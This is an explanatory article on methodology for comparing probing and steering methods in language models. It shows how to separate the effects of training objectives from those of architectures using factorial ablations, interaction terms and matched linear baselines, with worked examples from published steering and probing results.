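# Comparing probing methods: separating the effect of the training objective from the effect of the probe architecture

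## What a probing method is made of

Researchers use probing to find out what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. A large language model, for instance, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. A probe is a small function that researchers fit to activations to read out or locate one piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Fitting the probe does not change the network.

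Researchers were fitting classifiers to word vectors by 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of image-recognition networks. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the higher its score. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that linear probes work because transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass information between their components through linear maps, which forces features into a form that a linear probe can also read.

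### A probe for true sentences

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes to tell true statements from false ones. Many of their statements follow a template that places a city in a country, such as Tokyo in Japan (true) or Chicago in Canada (false). They ran each statement through a language model, saved an activation, and fitted a probe to the activations and their true/false labels.

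Suppose an activation had three entries instead of several thousand. The Tokyo sentence gives (0.9, −0.2, 1.1) and the Chicago sentence gives (0.8, −0.1, 0.2). A linear probe with weights (1, 0.5, 2) and constant −2 scores them 1.0 and −0.85. The logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns these scores into probabilities of truth of 0.73 and 0.30. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies both sentences correctly.

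Somebody had to make a good many decisions before that probe existed, and each of them can change how well it does.

The first part of a probing method is the data, with labels if there are any. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlates strongly (r = 0.85) with the log probability that the model LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. A probe fitted only to those statements could therefore track the probability of the text instead of its truth. The correlation is negative (r = −0.63) when the statements contain "not", so Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on the plain and negated statements together.

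A probing method also specifies an extraction site, meaning the layer and token position from which activations are taken. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 and the punctuation mark that closes the sentence. They had narrowed the choice by copying single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and measuring how far the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". When they used the last word instead, the main variation in the activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

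The objective is the quantity that fitting minimises or maximises. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label, which is 0.31 for the Tokyo sentence above and 0.36 for the Chicago one. A linear probe that minimises cross-entropy is a logistic regression. A pairwise objective instead favours probes that score the true sentence far above the false one. The margin here is 1.85, and adding ten to both scores would not change it. A pairwise objective therefore does not determine the probe's constant, so the cut-off has to be set another way.

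The architecture is the family of functions from which fitting picks one, and it includes the rule for combining scores across tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several architectures for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest scores each token linearly and takes the mean. Another passes each activation through a small multi-layer network before averaging. An attention probe computes a value and a weight for each token and returns the weighted average of the values, so a few relevant tokens can dominate the score of a long prompt. In the single-head attention probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the value and the score that determines the weight are both linear in the activation, whereas Kramár and colleagues first pass the activation through a small network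 and use several heads. The architecture can also differ between fitting and use. For one baseline, Kramár and colleagues fit a mean-pooled linear probe, then replace the mean with the maximum of a running average at test time.

Two teams can agree on all of this and still get different probes, because they may fit them with different optimisers, numbers of steps, penalties on large weights or random starting points. Alain and Bengio liked linear probes partly because minimising cross-entropy over them is a convex problem, so there are no poor local minima. Probes with hidden layers lack that guarantee. Kramár and colleagues found high variance between random starts, particularly for non-linear probes, and take advantage of it by training many probes and keeping a good one. The balance of the classes during fitting also matters. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring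 Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe performed much worse than a matched mean-pooled linear probe. Class balancing improved the attention probe substantially, but it still performed worse than the linear one.

The last two components are the threshold and the evaluation metric. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted mix of false alarms and misses on validation data, with false alarms weighted more heavily. Kantamneni and colleagues report AUROC, which needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). A probe that ranks prompts well but has a badly placed threshold will have a high AUROC and a high error rate.

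Belinkov makes a similar point formally, writing the performance of a probing experiment as a function of the probe, the data used to fit and test it, the network under study, and that network's training data. He warns that interactions between these components raise further questions.

### Six methods, taken apart

In the probing literature, "method" usually refers to all the parts of a method together. The table below splits six methods into their parts. Its first two rows follow Marks and Tegmark, the attention probe follows Kramár and colleagues, and the sparse-autoencoder probe follows Kantamneni and colleagues. The other two need a brief introduction.

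*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. It uses contrast pairs, two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, here the same question answered "Yes" and "No". The loss is low when the probe gives the two answers probabilities that add up to one and are away from 0.5.

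*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search. The method starts from a guess about the algorithm a network follows and searches for a part of the activation that plays the role of one variable in that algorithm. It tests that part with an interchange intervention, replacing it on one input with the same part from another input and checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

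| Method | Data and labels | Layer and token | Objective | Architecture | Fitting | Threshold; metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | Statements labelled true or false | Middle layer, closing punctuation | Cross-entropy | Linear | Iterative optimisation | 0.5; accuracy |
| Difference in means | Statements labelled true or false | Middle layer, closing punctuation | No explicit loss | Linear | Subtract the mean false activation from the mean true one | 0.5; accuracy |
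| Contrast-consistent search | Contrast pairs, no labels | Last layer, last token | Consistency plus confidence | Linear | Ten runs, keep the lowest loss | 0.5 on the pair's averaged score; accuracy |
| Distributed alignment search | Input pairs with the output the guessed algorithm predicts | Chosen layer and position | Cross-entropy on the network's output after an interchange intervention | Rotation that isolates a linear subspace | Gradient descent, network frozen | No threshold; share of interventions with the predicted effect |
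| Attention probe | Prompts labelled harmful or harmless | Middle layer, all tokens | Cross-entropy | Small network per token, then a learned weighted average | Gradient descent on the full dataset | Set on validation data; weighted error rate |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | Prompts with yes/no labels | Chosen layer, last token | Cross-entropy plus a penalty on weights | Fixed encoder, then linear on a few selected features | Settings chosen on validation data | No threshold; AUROC |

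Logistic regression and difference in means use the same data, site and architecture, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the objective. Most other pairs of rows differ in several columns. For example, contrast-consistent search and logistic regression are both linear, but contrast-consistent search uses no labels, requires paired inputs and, in the original papers, reads a different layer and token.

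The sparse-autoencoder probe also depends on a second training run, which is easy to overlook. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. It is trained before the probe, with its own data and objective. Kantamneni and colleagues also fit the probe differently from the ordinary baseline, using one kind of weight penalty for probes on autoencoder features and another for logistic regression on raw activations.

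Different names can also make methods seem less alike than they are. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes linear probes and distributed alignment search in the same mathematical language. Each yields a new set of axes for the activation, with the concept confined to a few of them. On that description, the two can share an architecture and differ in their training signal, since a probe is trained on labels and distributed alignment search is trained on the network's behaviour under intervention.

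### When two parts change at once

In a hypothetical comparison, method A is a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.80. Method B uses a new contrastive loss and a two-layer network instead of a linear probe, and it reaches 0.88 on the same test set. Its inventors attribute the improvement to the loss.

They may be right, but the two scores are not enough to show it. Showing it would also require scores for a linear probe trained with the new loss and a two-layer network trained with cross-entropy. If the linear probe scored 0.88 and the two-layer network 0.80, the gain would come from the loss. If those scores were swapped, it would come from the architecture. If both scored 0.80, the gain would require the two changes together. The new loss might even be harmful, for example if the linear probe scored 0.76 and the two-layer network 0.92. All of these outcomes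 are consistent with the published 0.80 and 0.88. A larger test set would make those two scores more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

This comparison is confounded because two or more choices change together, so their effects can't be separated. The term comes from the statistics of experimental design. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, says confounding means that "we have lost the ability to estimate some effects".

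*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which uses probes to characterise training data, is a real case much like the invented one. It deploys a linear probe trained with a contrastive pairwise objective and an attention probe trained with per-token cross-entropy, so comparing the two would show little about the effect of attention itself. The paper also reports classification metrics for variants it did not deploy, including linear probes trained with cross-entropy, so readers can make a cleaner comparison.

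Grouping probes into families can also confound the training objective with the architecture. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) divides probes into geometry-oriented ones (support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between classes, and difference in means) and statistics-based ones (logistic regression and a multi-layer network). Only the multi-layer network is nonlinear, so a difference between the family averages could come from the objective or the architecture. Comparing logistic regression with the support vector machine would be a fairer test of the objective, and comparing it with the multi-layer network would be a fairer test of the architecture.

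In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed the failure to identify the sources of empirical gains among four bad habits of the field, and said their own papers had shown such habits too. They wrote that authors too often propose many changes without proper ablations, which remove or swap changes to see which ones matter. Their main example is a series of published improvements that were credited to new network architectures. Later work traced the gains to better hyperparameter tuning and found that a plain recurrent network, hardly changed since 1997, performed best once every model was tuned equally well.

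Lipton and Steinhardt called ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and sometimes too expensive to run. Expense is a weaker reason to skip ablations for probes than for whole networks, since a probe is small and one set of stored activations can serve many probes. Training probes can still be expensive, though. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts raised their costs more than tenfold.

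### Three questions for a comparison

Whether confounding is a problem depends on what the comparison is for.

Someone who has to deploy a monitor next month needs to choose a whole method, including its data, loss, architecture and tuning. If method B catches more attacks than method A at the same cost and false-alarm rate, B is the better choice, whatever the reason. Choosing between them requires a fair test, but it doesn't require separating the effects of their components. Kantamneni and colleagues designed such a test. They simulate a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best probing method for each task, then measure whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the available methods raises the score on test data.

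A researcher who wants to know which part of a probing method causes a gain has to separate the parts. So does an engineer who can only use a linear probe and wants to know whether another method's loss would improve it. Hooker (1995) argues in *Testing Heuristics* that competitive testing shows which algorithm is faster but not why, and that it suits development better than research. He recommends controlled experiments instead. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) gives a simple example from probing. To compare four datasets, it keeps the layers, pooling, loss, optimiser and number of training passes the same, so the dataset is the only experimental variable.

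Separating the effect of the training objective from that of the probe architecture is necessary, but not enough, to determine what B's gain shows about the model being probed. If the gain comes from B's larger architecture, the model may hold the information in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division with a multi-layer network as its output stage. That output stage reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20% in runs where the model had not converged on a linear-friendly solution. Alternatively, the larger probe may have learned the task itself from its training examples, so that its score reflects the probe more than the model. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises this concern.

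A probe can score highly even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed an image classifier before any training and found that its random layers cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

A probe can also read information that the model never uses. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing, because a probe's accuracy shows that activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions. If B's new loss finds a direction that classifies better than A's, the model may still not rely on that direction. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation along each direction and measure the effect on the output.

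## Crossing objectives with architectures

A factorial ablation runs every combination of the choices under study. Two objectives and two architectures make four combinations, or cells, including the two missing from the hypothetical comparison of methods A and B. The data, extraction site and tuning effort stay the same in every cell.

### Main effects, simple effects and interactions

Statisticians model the score from objective i and architecture j as

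yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + (ab)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the mean over all cells, aᵢ is the amount by which objective i raises or lowers it, and bⱼ is the same for architecture j. The interaction term (ab)ᵢⱼ is the rest of the cell's expected score. The last term is random error, for instance from the probe's starting weights. By convention, the a terms sum to zero, as do the b terms and each row and column of interaction terms, so that every term has a unique value.

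Suppose the two missing probes reach AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83:

| | Linear probe | Two-layer network | Effect of architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| New loss | 0.82 | 0.88 | +0.06 |
| Effect of loss | +0.02 | +0.05 | |

The last row and column contain simple effects, meaning the change due to one choice at a fixed setting of the other. The main effect of a choice is the average of its simple effects, which is 0.035 for the loss and 0.045 for the architecture. The two main effects sum to the 0.08 difference between A and B.

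The new loss helps the two-layer network by 0.03 more than it helps the linear probe. This difference of differences, 0.88 − 0.83 − 0.82 + 0.80 = 0.03, measures the interaction and is the same whichever factor one starts from. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, defines interactions this way. Other papers halve the number, so values from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same definition.

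The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the metric. A training loss that halves the gap between a probe's AUROC and 1 would lift a weak probe from 0.80 to 0.90 and a better one from 0.90 to 0.95. The interaction is −0.05 in AUROC but zero in the logarithm of the remaining error, 1 − AUROC. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, particularly when some probes are close to a perfect score.

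### Changing one part at a time

Most ablations in machine learning are not factorial. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the two basic patterns. Leave-one-out ablation removes one component at a time from the full system, and add-one-in ablation adds components one by one to a baseline. The guide warns that even a clean ablation of this kind does not show that the components are independent.

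A case from activation steering shows how badly this can go wrong. Steering is closely related to probing, but it changes activations instead of reading them, typically by adding a vector that pushes the model's output towards some topic or trait. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) crossed two architectures with two objectives. One architecture adds the same multiple of the vector at every token, while the other computes a separate multiple for each token from its activation. The likelihood objective maximises the probability of a response that shows the desired trait. The matching objective minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the model computes when a prompt asks for the trait. The scores below are from AxBench, which grades steered text from 0 to 2, and are for versions that intervene at every layer of Google's Gemma-2 models.

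| Model | Likelihood, constant | Likelihood, per token | Matching, constant | Matching, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.783 | 0.871 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.757 | 0.827 | 1.053 | 1.120 |

On the 2B model, someone who started from the baseline of 0.792 and tried each change alone would have seen the score fall both times. They would probably have dropped both changes and missed the best cell in the row. Leave-one-out ablation instead overstates the components' combined contribution. Going back to a constant multiple lowers the score by 0.088, and going back to the likelihood objective lowers it by 0.181, so the two components seem to add 0.269 together. But the full system is only 0.079 better than the baseline. The interaction is 0.190, larger than either main effect.

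On the 9B model, the matching objective adds 0.296 with a constant multiple and 0.293 with a per-token one, an interaction of −0.003. Changing one part at a time would therefore have given the right answer, but confirming that required running the fourth cell.

The benefits of components can also overlap. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) crossed four features of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. One feature raised answer quality by 0.29 on its own, but by about 0.06 when a second feature was also on. The interaction was −0.12 (by the halved definition), and its 95% interval excluded zero. The other interactions were indistinguishable from zero, so the features' effects were mostly additive.

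### Missing cells

When an experiment leaves out cells, some effects become aliased, or confounded. The original comparison of A and B has only two cells, and the difference between their scores is the sum of both main effects. Adding a third cell, the linear probe with the new loss, helps only partly. Its gain over A is the simple effect of the loss on linear probes, which equals the main effect of the loss minus half the interaction. Three cells aren't enough to separate those two quantities.

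Skipping cells is still often sensible, because their number doubles with every two-way choice. If a researcher wants to study the loss, the architecture and the training data but can run only four of the eight cells, a good selection is the cell where everything is old plus the three cells where exactly two things are new. Each pair of settings for any two factors then occurs once, and the three main effects are no longer aliased with one another. However, each is still aliased with the interaction of the other two factors. If the new loss works especially well with the new architecture, the results will look like an effect of the data.

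*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a larger design of this type, running eight of the sixteen combinations of four components. These eight keep main effects separate from all two-factor interactions, but those interactions are aliased with each other in pairs. The combination that the main effects predicted to be best was not among the eight, so the researchers ran it as one extra cell to check whether the effects add up. They also noticed that two components used the same validation tool, so the effect of one partly included the other's, and choosing different cells would not fix this overlap.

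*CONCORD-Rec* limits the number of experiments differently. It runs all eight combinations of its three main factors, but adds a fourth factor only to the best combinations and the most informative controls.

Some cells in the grid are empty because the combination cannot exist. Difference in means produces one direction by subtraction, so it has no two-layer version. Attention over tokens needs activations from more than one token, so it cannot be used if the researcher saved only one. Giving such cells a zero or a predicted score would be a mistake. It is safer to analyse the largest complete grid and compare any method left out of it only with its neighbours. Heyman and Vandeputte did this with difference in means, which they tried only for constant steering. If a researcher modifies an objective to fit an architecture, the modified version should count as a separate objective.

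### Seeds, datasets and intervals

A single run per cell gives no estimate of the error. A three-by-three grid yields nine scores, and the model above has nine free parameters (one mean, two for the objectives, two for the architectures and four for the interactions), so noise and interaction cannot be distinguished. Repeating each cell with new random seeds makes it possible to separate them. If single runs have standard deviation σ and each cell of a two-by-two grid has r independent seeds, the standard error is σ/√r for a main effect and 2σ/√r for the difference of differences. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

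A language model that produces or grades the output adds noise beyond the variation across seeds. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for factorial tests of AI systems, treats the score as random because the same configuration can get different ratings on different runs.

More seeds on one dataset only make the estimate for that dataset more precise. To find out whether an effect holds more widely, researchers can use datasets as blocks. They run every cell on every dataset and take differences within each one, which cancels out the dataset's difficulty. *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) is an example from outside probing. It tested 16 variants of an algorithm on 29 benchmark functions with 30 runs per cell, 13,920 runs in all. It treated the function as the unit of inference, so the sample size for each effect was 29, regardless of the number of runs per function. The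 full grid also let the researchers check a component that keeps elite solutions. It seemed useful until they restricted the comparison to part of the grid, where they found no evidence of an independent effect (p = 0.58).

With n datasets, the usual 95% interval for an effect is the mean of the n paired differences plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and t comes from Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For four datasets, t is 3.18, so the intervals are wide.

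### Three objectives and three interventions

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, ran a nearly complete factorial ablation in order to test a new steering objective. They trained three kinds of intervention:

- A steering vector adds a learned vector w to the activation, which becomes h + αw plus a constant. The steering factor α sets the strength.
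- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the output of a linear layer inside the model from xW to xW + αxW₁W₂ᵀ. The two small matrices have four columns each.
- LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) edits activations inside a four-dimensional subspace, and only at some of the prompt's tokens. The activation becomes h + α(hW₁ + b − hW₂)W₂ᵀ.

Each example has an instruction x, an ordinary response y⁻ and a steered response y⁺ that works in the target concept. One concept was "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Write P for the original model's probabilities and Pₛ for those of the steered model. The objectives were:

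- Language modelling minimises −log Pₛ(y⁺|x), so it simply makes the steered response more likely.
- BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation) compares both responses with the original model. It computes Δ = log[Pₛ(y⁺|x)/P(y⁺|x)] − log[Pₛ(y⁻|x)/P(y⁻|x)] and minimises −log σ(αβΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. A negative α reverses the steering and swaps the preferred response.
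- RePS (reference-free preference steering) drops the comparison with the original model, on the grounds that steered text is supposed to be unlikely under it. It computes Δ⁺ = (k/|y⁺|) log Pₛ(y⁺|x) − (1/|y⁻|) log Pₛ(y⁻|x), where |y| is the length of a response. The weight k is log P(y⁻|x) − log P(y⁺|x), or 1 if that is larger. A matching term Δ⁻ favours the ordinary response when the steering is reversed or removed, and the loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

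Wu and colleagues tuned every pair of objective and intervention with 72 runs on the 2B and 9B models and 168 on the larger ones. They used four sets of 500 concepts for the smaller models, each set drawn from one layer of one model, and a single set of 100 concepts for the larger models. The score is AxBench's harmonic mean of three grades for concept use, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

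| Intervention | Objective | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| | Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
| | Language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
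| | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
| | Language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| | RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| Prompting | – | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

The team skipped BiPO on the 12B and 27B models because it had done badly on the smaller ones, so the overall averages for BiPO and RePS cover different sets of models. The RePS vector averages 0.896 over all six columns, and the BiPO vector averages 0.192 over four. On the four columns they share, the RePS vector averages 0.720. The larger models score higher with any reasonable objective, so including them inflates the apparent difference from 0.53 to 0.70.

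### Splitting a gap between two corners

Suppose an earlier method trains LoRA with language modelling and a new one trains a steering vector with RePS. On the 9B layer-20 set they score 0.578 and 0.892, a gap of 0.314. Because the methods differ in both objective and architecture, we can't tell from these two scores alone how much of the gap is due to the objective.

The same four scores give different splits between objective and intervention, depending on which is changed first. Changing the objective to RePS first raises LoRA's score from 0.578 to 0.631, a gain of 0.053, and switching to a steering vector then adds 0.261. Switching to a steering vector first raises the score by 0.210 to 0.788, and RePS then adds 0.104, about twice its gain in the first order. The difference of 0.051 between the two RePS gains is the interaction between objective and intervention.

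| Order | Due to objective | Due to intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Objective first | 0.053 | 0.261 |
| Intervention first | 0.104 | 0.210 |
| Average | 0.079 | 0.236 |

Both orders are valid, because the gain from the new loss depends on the architecture. An engineer who has to keep LoRA can expect a gain of about 0.053, and one who already uses steering vectors can expect about 0.104. Averaging each factor's effect over both orders gives a fair single summary, and with two factors these averages equal the main effects. With three or more factors, the averages over all orders (known in game theory as Shapley values) still add up to the gap, but the main effects may not, because they can leave out a three-way interaction.

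The interaction of 0.051 is also weak evidence that RePS suits steering vectors better than it suits LoRA, because Wu and colleagues used one seed per cell. When they repeated some runs with identical settings, the best steering scores differed by up to 0.05. Those repeats used a small development set, and averages over 500 concepts should vary less, but one seed per cell is not enough to estimate how much less.

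The intervention's apparent effect in these numbers, three times that of the objective, depends on which objectives are in the grid. Across all nine cells for the 9B layer-20 set, the objective accounts for about 90% of the variance in scores and the intervention for 6%. Without BiPO, the objective's share falls to about 10% and the intervention's rises to 88%. *CAFE* is built to report how much variation each factor explains. Such percentages help in deciding what to tune next, but they describe only the options tested, and one very poor option can dominate them.

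### A gap between published methods

The same arithmetic applies to results from separate papers if someone has run an intermediate cell. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark of that name and a steering method called ReFT-r1, which scores 0.630 on the 9B layer-20 set. The RePS vector scores 0.892, but its preference objective explains only part of the 0.262 gap. A steering vector that Wu and colleagues trained with ordinary language modelling scores 0.788, so the change from language modelling to the preference objective accounts for 0.104, and all other differences account for 0.158.

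"Everything else" includes several differences. During training, ReFT-r1 sets the strength of its vector from the tokens on which the concept is most active, and it penalizes activity at the other tokens. Strictly speaking, that penalty is part of the objective, so even this split doesn't completely separate the objective from everything else. The tuning and the steering factor also differ. The later paper draws the factor at random during training, from values between 2 and 20 for steering vectors on these models.

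Heyman and Vandeputte trained a single-layer constant vector for likelihood without ReFT-r1's token-dependent strength, and it scored 0.633 on the same set. That mechanism therefore seems to make almost no difference to the score, which leaves the steering factor and the tuning as the likelier sources of the 0.158. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 0.024 for a vector trained for language modelling with the factor fixed at one, compared with 0.788 with sampled factors. The two figures come from different papers and other settings may have changed too, but the difference is much larger than any effect of RePS.

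This also casts some doubt on BiPO's poor results. Wu and colleagues trained BiPO with a factor of one, reversed for negative steering, but trained the other two objectives with sampled factors. They say they chose BiPO's factors to suit it, but its deficit of more than half a point still reflects both the loss and a different training recipe.

No published result combines ReFT-r1's architecture with the RePS objective, so the split into 0.104 and 0.158 comes only from changing the architecture first and then the objective. Changing the objective first might divide the total of 0.262 quite differently.

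### Across datasets

Wu and colleagues describe RePS as consistently better than language modelling, which holds for steering vectors and LoRA in all six columns but not for LoReFT. On the 2B layer-10 set, LoReFT scores 0.758 with RePS and 0.768 with language modelling, a difference too small to mean much with a single seed. On the 12B model, it scores 0.651 with RePS and 0.714 with language modelling. On the 27B model, LoReFT gains 0.307 from RePS, but both scores are far below those of the other interventions. Any average should exclude this 27B result because, according to the paper's appendix, tuning LoReFT properly at that size would have taken an impractical number of runs.

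Treating the four Gemma-2 sets as blocks gives a better idea of how general the effects are. The table below uses steering vectors and LoRA, averaging each effect over the settings of the other factor.

| Set | RePS minus language modelling | Steering vector minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | +0.091 | −0.045 |
| 2B, layer 20 | +0.054 | −0.171 |
| 9B, layer 20 | +0.079 | +0.236 |
| 9B, layer 31 | +0.064 | +0.011 |

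The objective's mean effect across the four sets is 0.072 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.097), and the intervention's is 0.008 (−0.26 to 0.28). Both intervals are rough and probably too narrow, since the four sets come from only two models. On the 9B layer-20 set alone, the intervention looked three times as important as the objective. Over all four, the objective has a modest and steady benefit, while the better intervention depends on the set.

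The reason is probably that the interventions act at different layers. A steering vector acts at the layer the set is named after, while LoRA acts at four fixed layers of each model, whichever set it is trained on. With RePS, LoRA scores 0.631 and 0.633 on the two 9B sets, while the steering vector drops from 0.892 at layer 20 to 0.624 at layer 31. The intervention types in the grid therefore also differ in the number of layers, their position and the rank, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A cleaner version would include LoRA at the same single layer as the steering vector. The development set adds a smaller bias. It consisted of three concepts from the 9B layer-20 set, which the team selected using steering vectors trained with RePS, so the tuning may favour RePS-trained steering vectors on that set.

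The comparison between RePS and language modelling doesn't fully isolate the objective either. AxBench's training data pairs some instructions with steered responses and others with ordinary ones. This is enough for language modelling, but preference objectives need both responses to the same instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore generated the missing ordinary responses, which gave them 72 pairs per concept. Because RePS used this extra data as well as a different loss, its advantage can't be attributed to the loss alone. A control could train on the same pairs without comparing the two responses, by maximising the probability of the steered response under steering and of the ordinary response with the steering direction removed.

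The RePS objective also differs between interventions. For steering vectors, its second term removes the vector's direction from the activation. LoRA and LoReFT have no single direction to remove, so RePS uses negative steering factors for them instead. This difference may explain part of the interaction between objective and intervention.

Bao and colleagues later compared language modelling with SimPO, the preference loss on which RePS builds, on the same benchmark. They learned the steering factor together with the vector instead of sampling it. The preference loss still did better on all three models, both for vectors that act on the whole text and for vectors that act on a few prompt tokens. But for whole-text vectors, its lead fell from 0.104 with sampled factors to 0.065 with learned ones on the 9B layer-20 set, and from 0.093 to 0.033 on the 2B layer-10 set. The benefit of a preference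 objective thus appears to depend on how training handles the steering factor, a third choice that the original grid held fixed for language modelling and RePS.

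## Building a fair linear baseline

The linear probe with the new loss usually takes the least compute of the cells missing from the comparison of A and B. This matched linear baseline uses the same data, objective, extraction site and tuning effort as the new method, and differs only in the function that turns activations into a score. If it does as well as the new method, the new architecture adds nothing on that task.

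### Replacing only the function

Suppose the new method passes each token's activation through a two-layer network, averages the results over the prompt, and trains on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Building its linear baseline takes six steps:

1. Replace the two-layer network with a weighted sum. A prompt's score becomes the mean of w·x over its tokens, as in the mean-pooled linear probe of Kramár and colleagues. This equals w times the mean activation, so one stored vector per prompt is enough.
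2. Read the activations from the same layer and tokens, ideally from the same saved file.
3. Train on the same examples, in the same pairs, with the same class balance and batch composition.
4. Minimise the same loss. If one of its terms refers to a part that the linear probe lacks, such as attention weights, drop the term and report the change.
5. Search for the linear probe's own best learning rate, weight penalty and number of steps, with as many trials and random seeds as the new method had.
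6. Apply the same threshold rule to the linear probe's own validation scores. Copying the new method's threshold would be a mistake, because the two probes' scores may be on different scales.

Step 2 can fail without any warning. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Some models, such as Mamba, return a block's output separately from the running total that the network adds it to, so saving only the total gives an activation from one block too early. In one widely used implementation of GPT-NeoX, only the last activation in the returned list has passed through a final normalisation.

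The methods being compared must also use the same rule for choosing the layer, and that rule must handle ties. On a task that tracks the depth of nested brackets, Jiang's probes reached perfect accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer changed with the random seed. For one small model, removing the probe's direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12–14% at one of the tied layers and had no effect at the other. Jiang therefore takes the shallowest layer where the probe's accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

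### A linear counterpart for each objective

| Objective of the new method | Linear counterpart |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on labels | Logistic regression |
| Pairwise logistic loss | Logistic regression on the difference between two activations, with no constant |
| Interchange-intervention loss | One direction, trained through the frozen network |
| Next-token loss, when the method edits activations | One vector added to the activation |
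| Next-token loss, when the method reads activations | An affine map into the network's own vocabulary output |
| Reconstruction error | Principal components |

Training a linear probe with the pairwise loss is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression, without an intercept, on the difference vectors x⁺ − x⁻. The loss is −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the positive and negative examples and σ is the logistic function. A linear probe scores an example as w·x + b, so the bias b cancels and s⁺ − s⁻ = w·(x⁺ − x⁻).

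For the interchange-intervention loss, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use a one-direction version of distributed alignment search. One of their sentence pairs begins "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". Let b and s be the activations at the same place in the two sentences, and let a be a direction of length one. The intervention replaces b with

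b + (s·a − b·a)a

The result has the second sentence's value along a and otherwise matches the first sentence's activation. For example, if b = (3, 1), s = (1, 4) and a = (0.6, 0.8), the values along a are 2.6 and 3.8, and the new activation is (3.72, 1.96). Training adjusts a to make "are" as likely as possible after the edited first sentence. Because this loss is computed through the rest of the network, it isn't convex in a, so the baseline needs as many random starts as the larger method.

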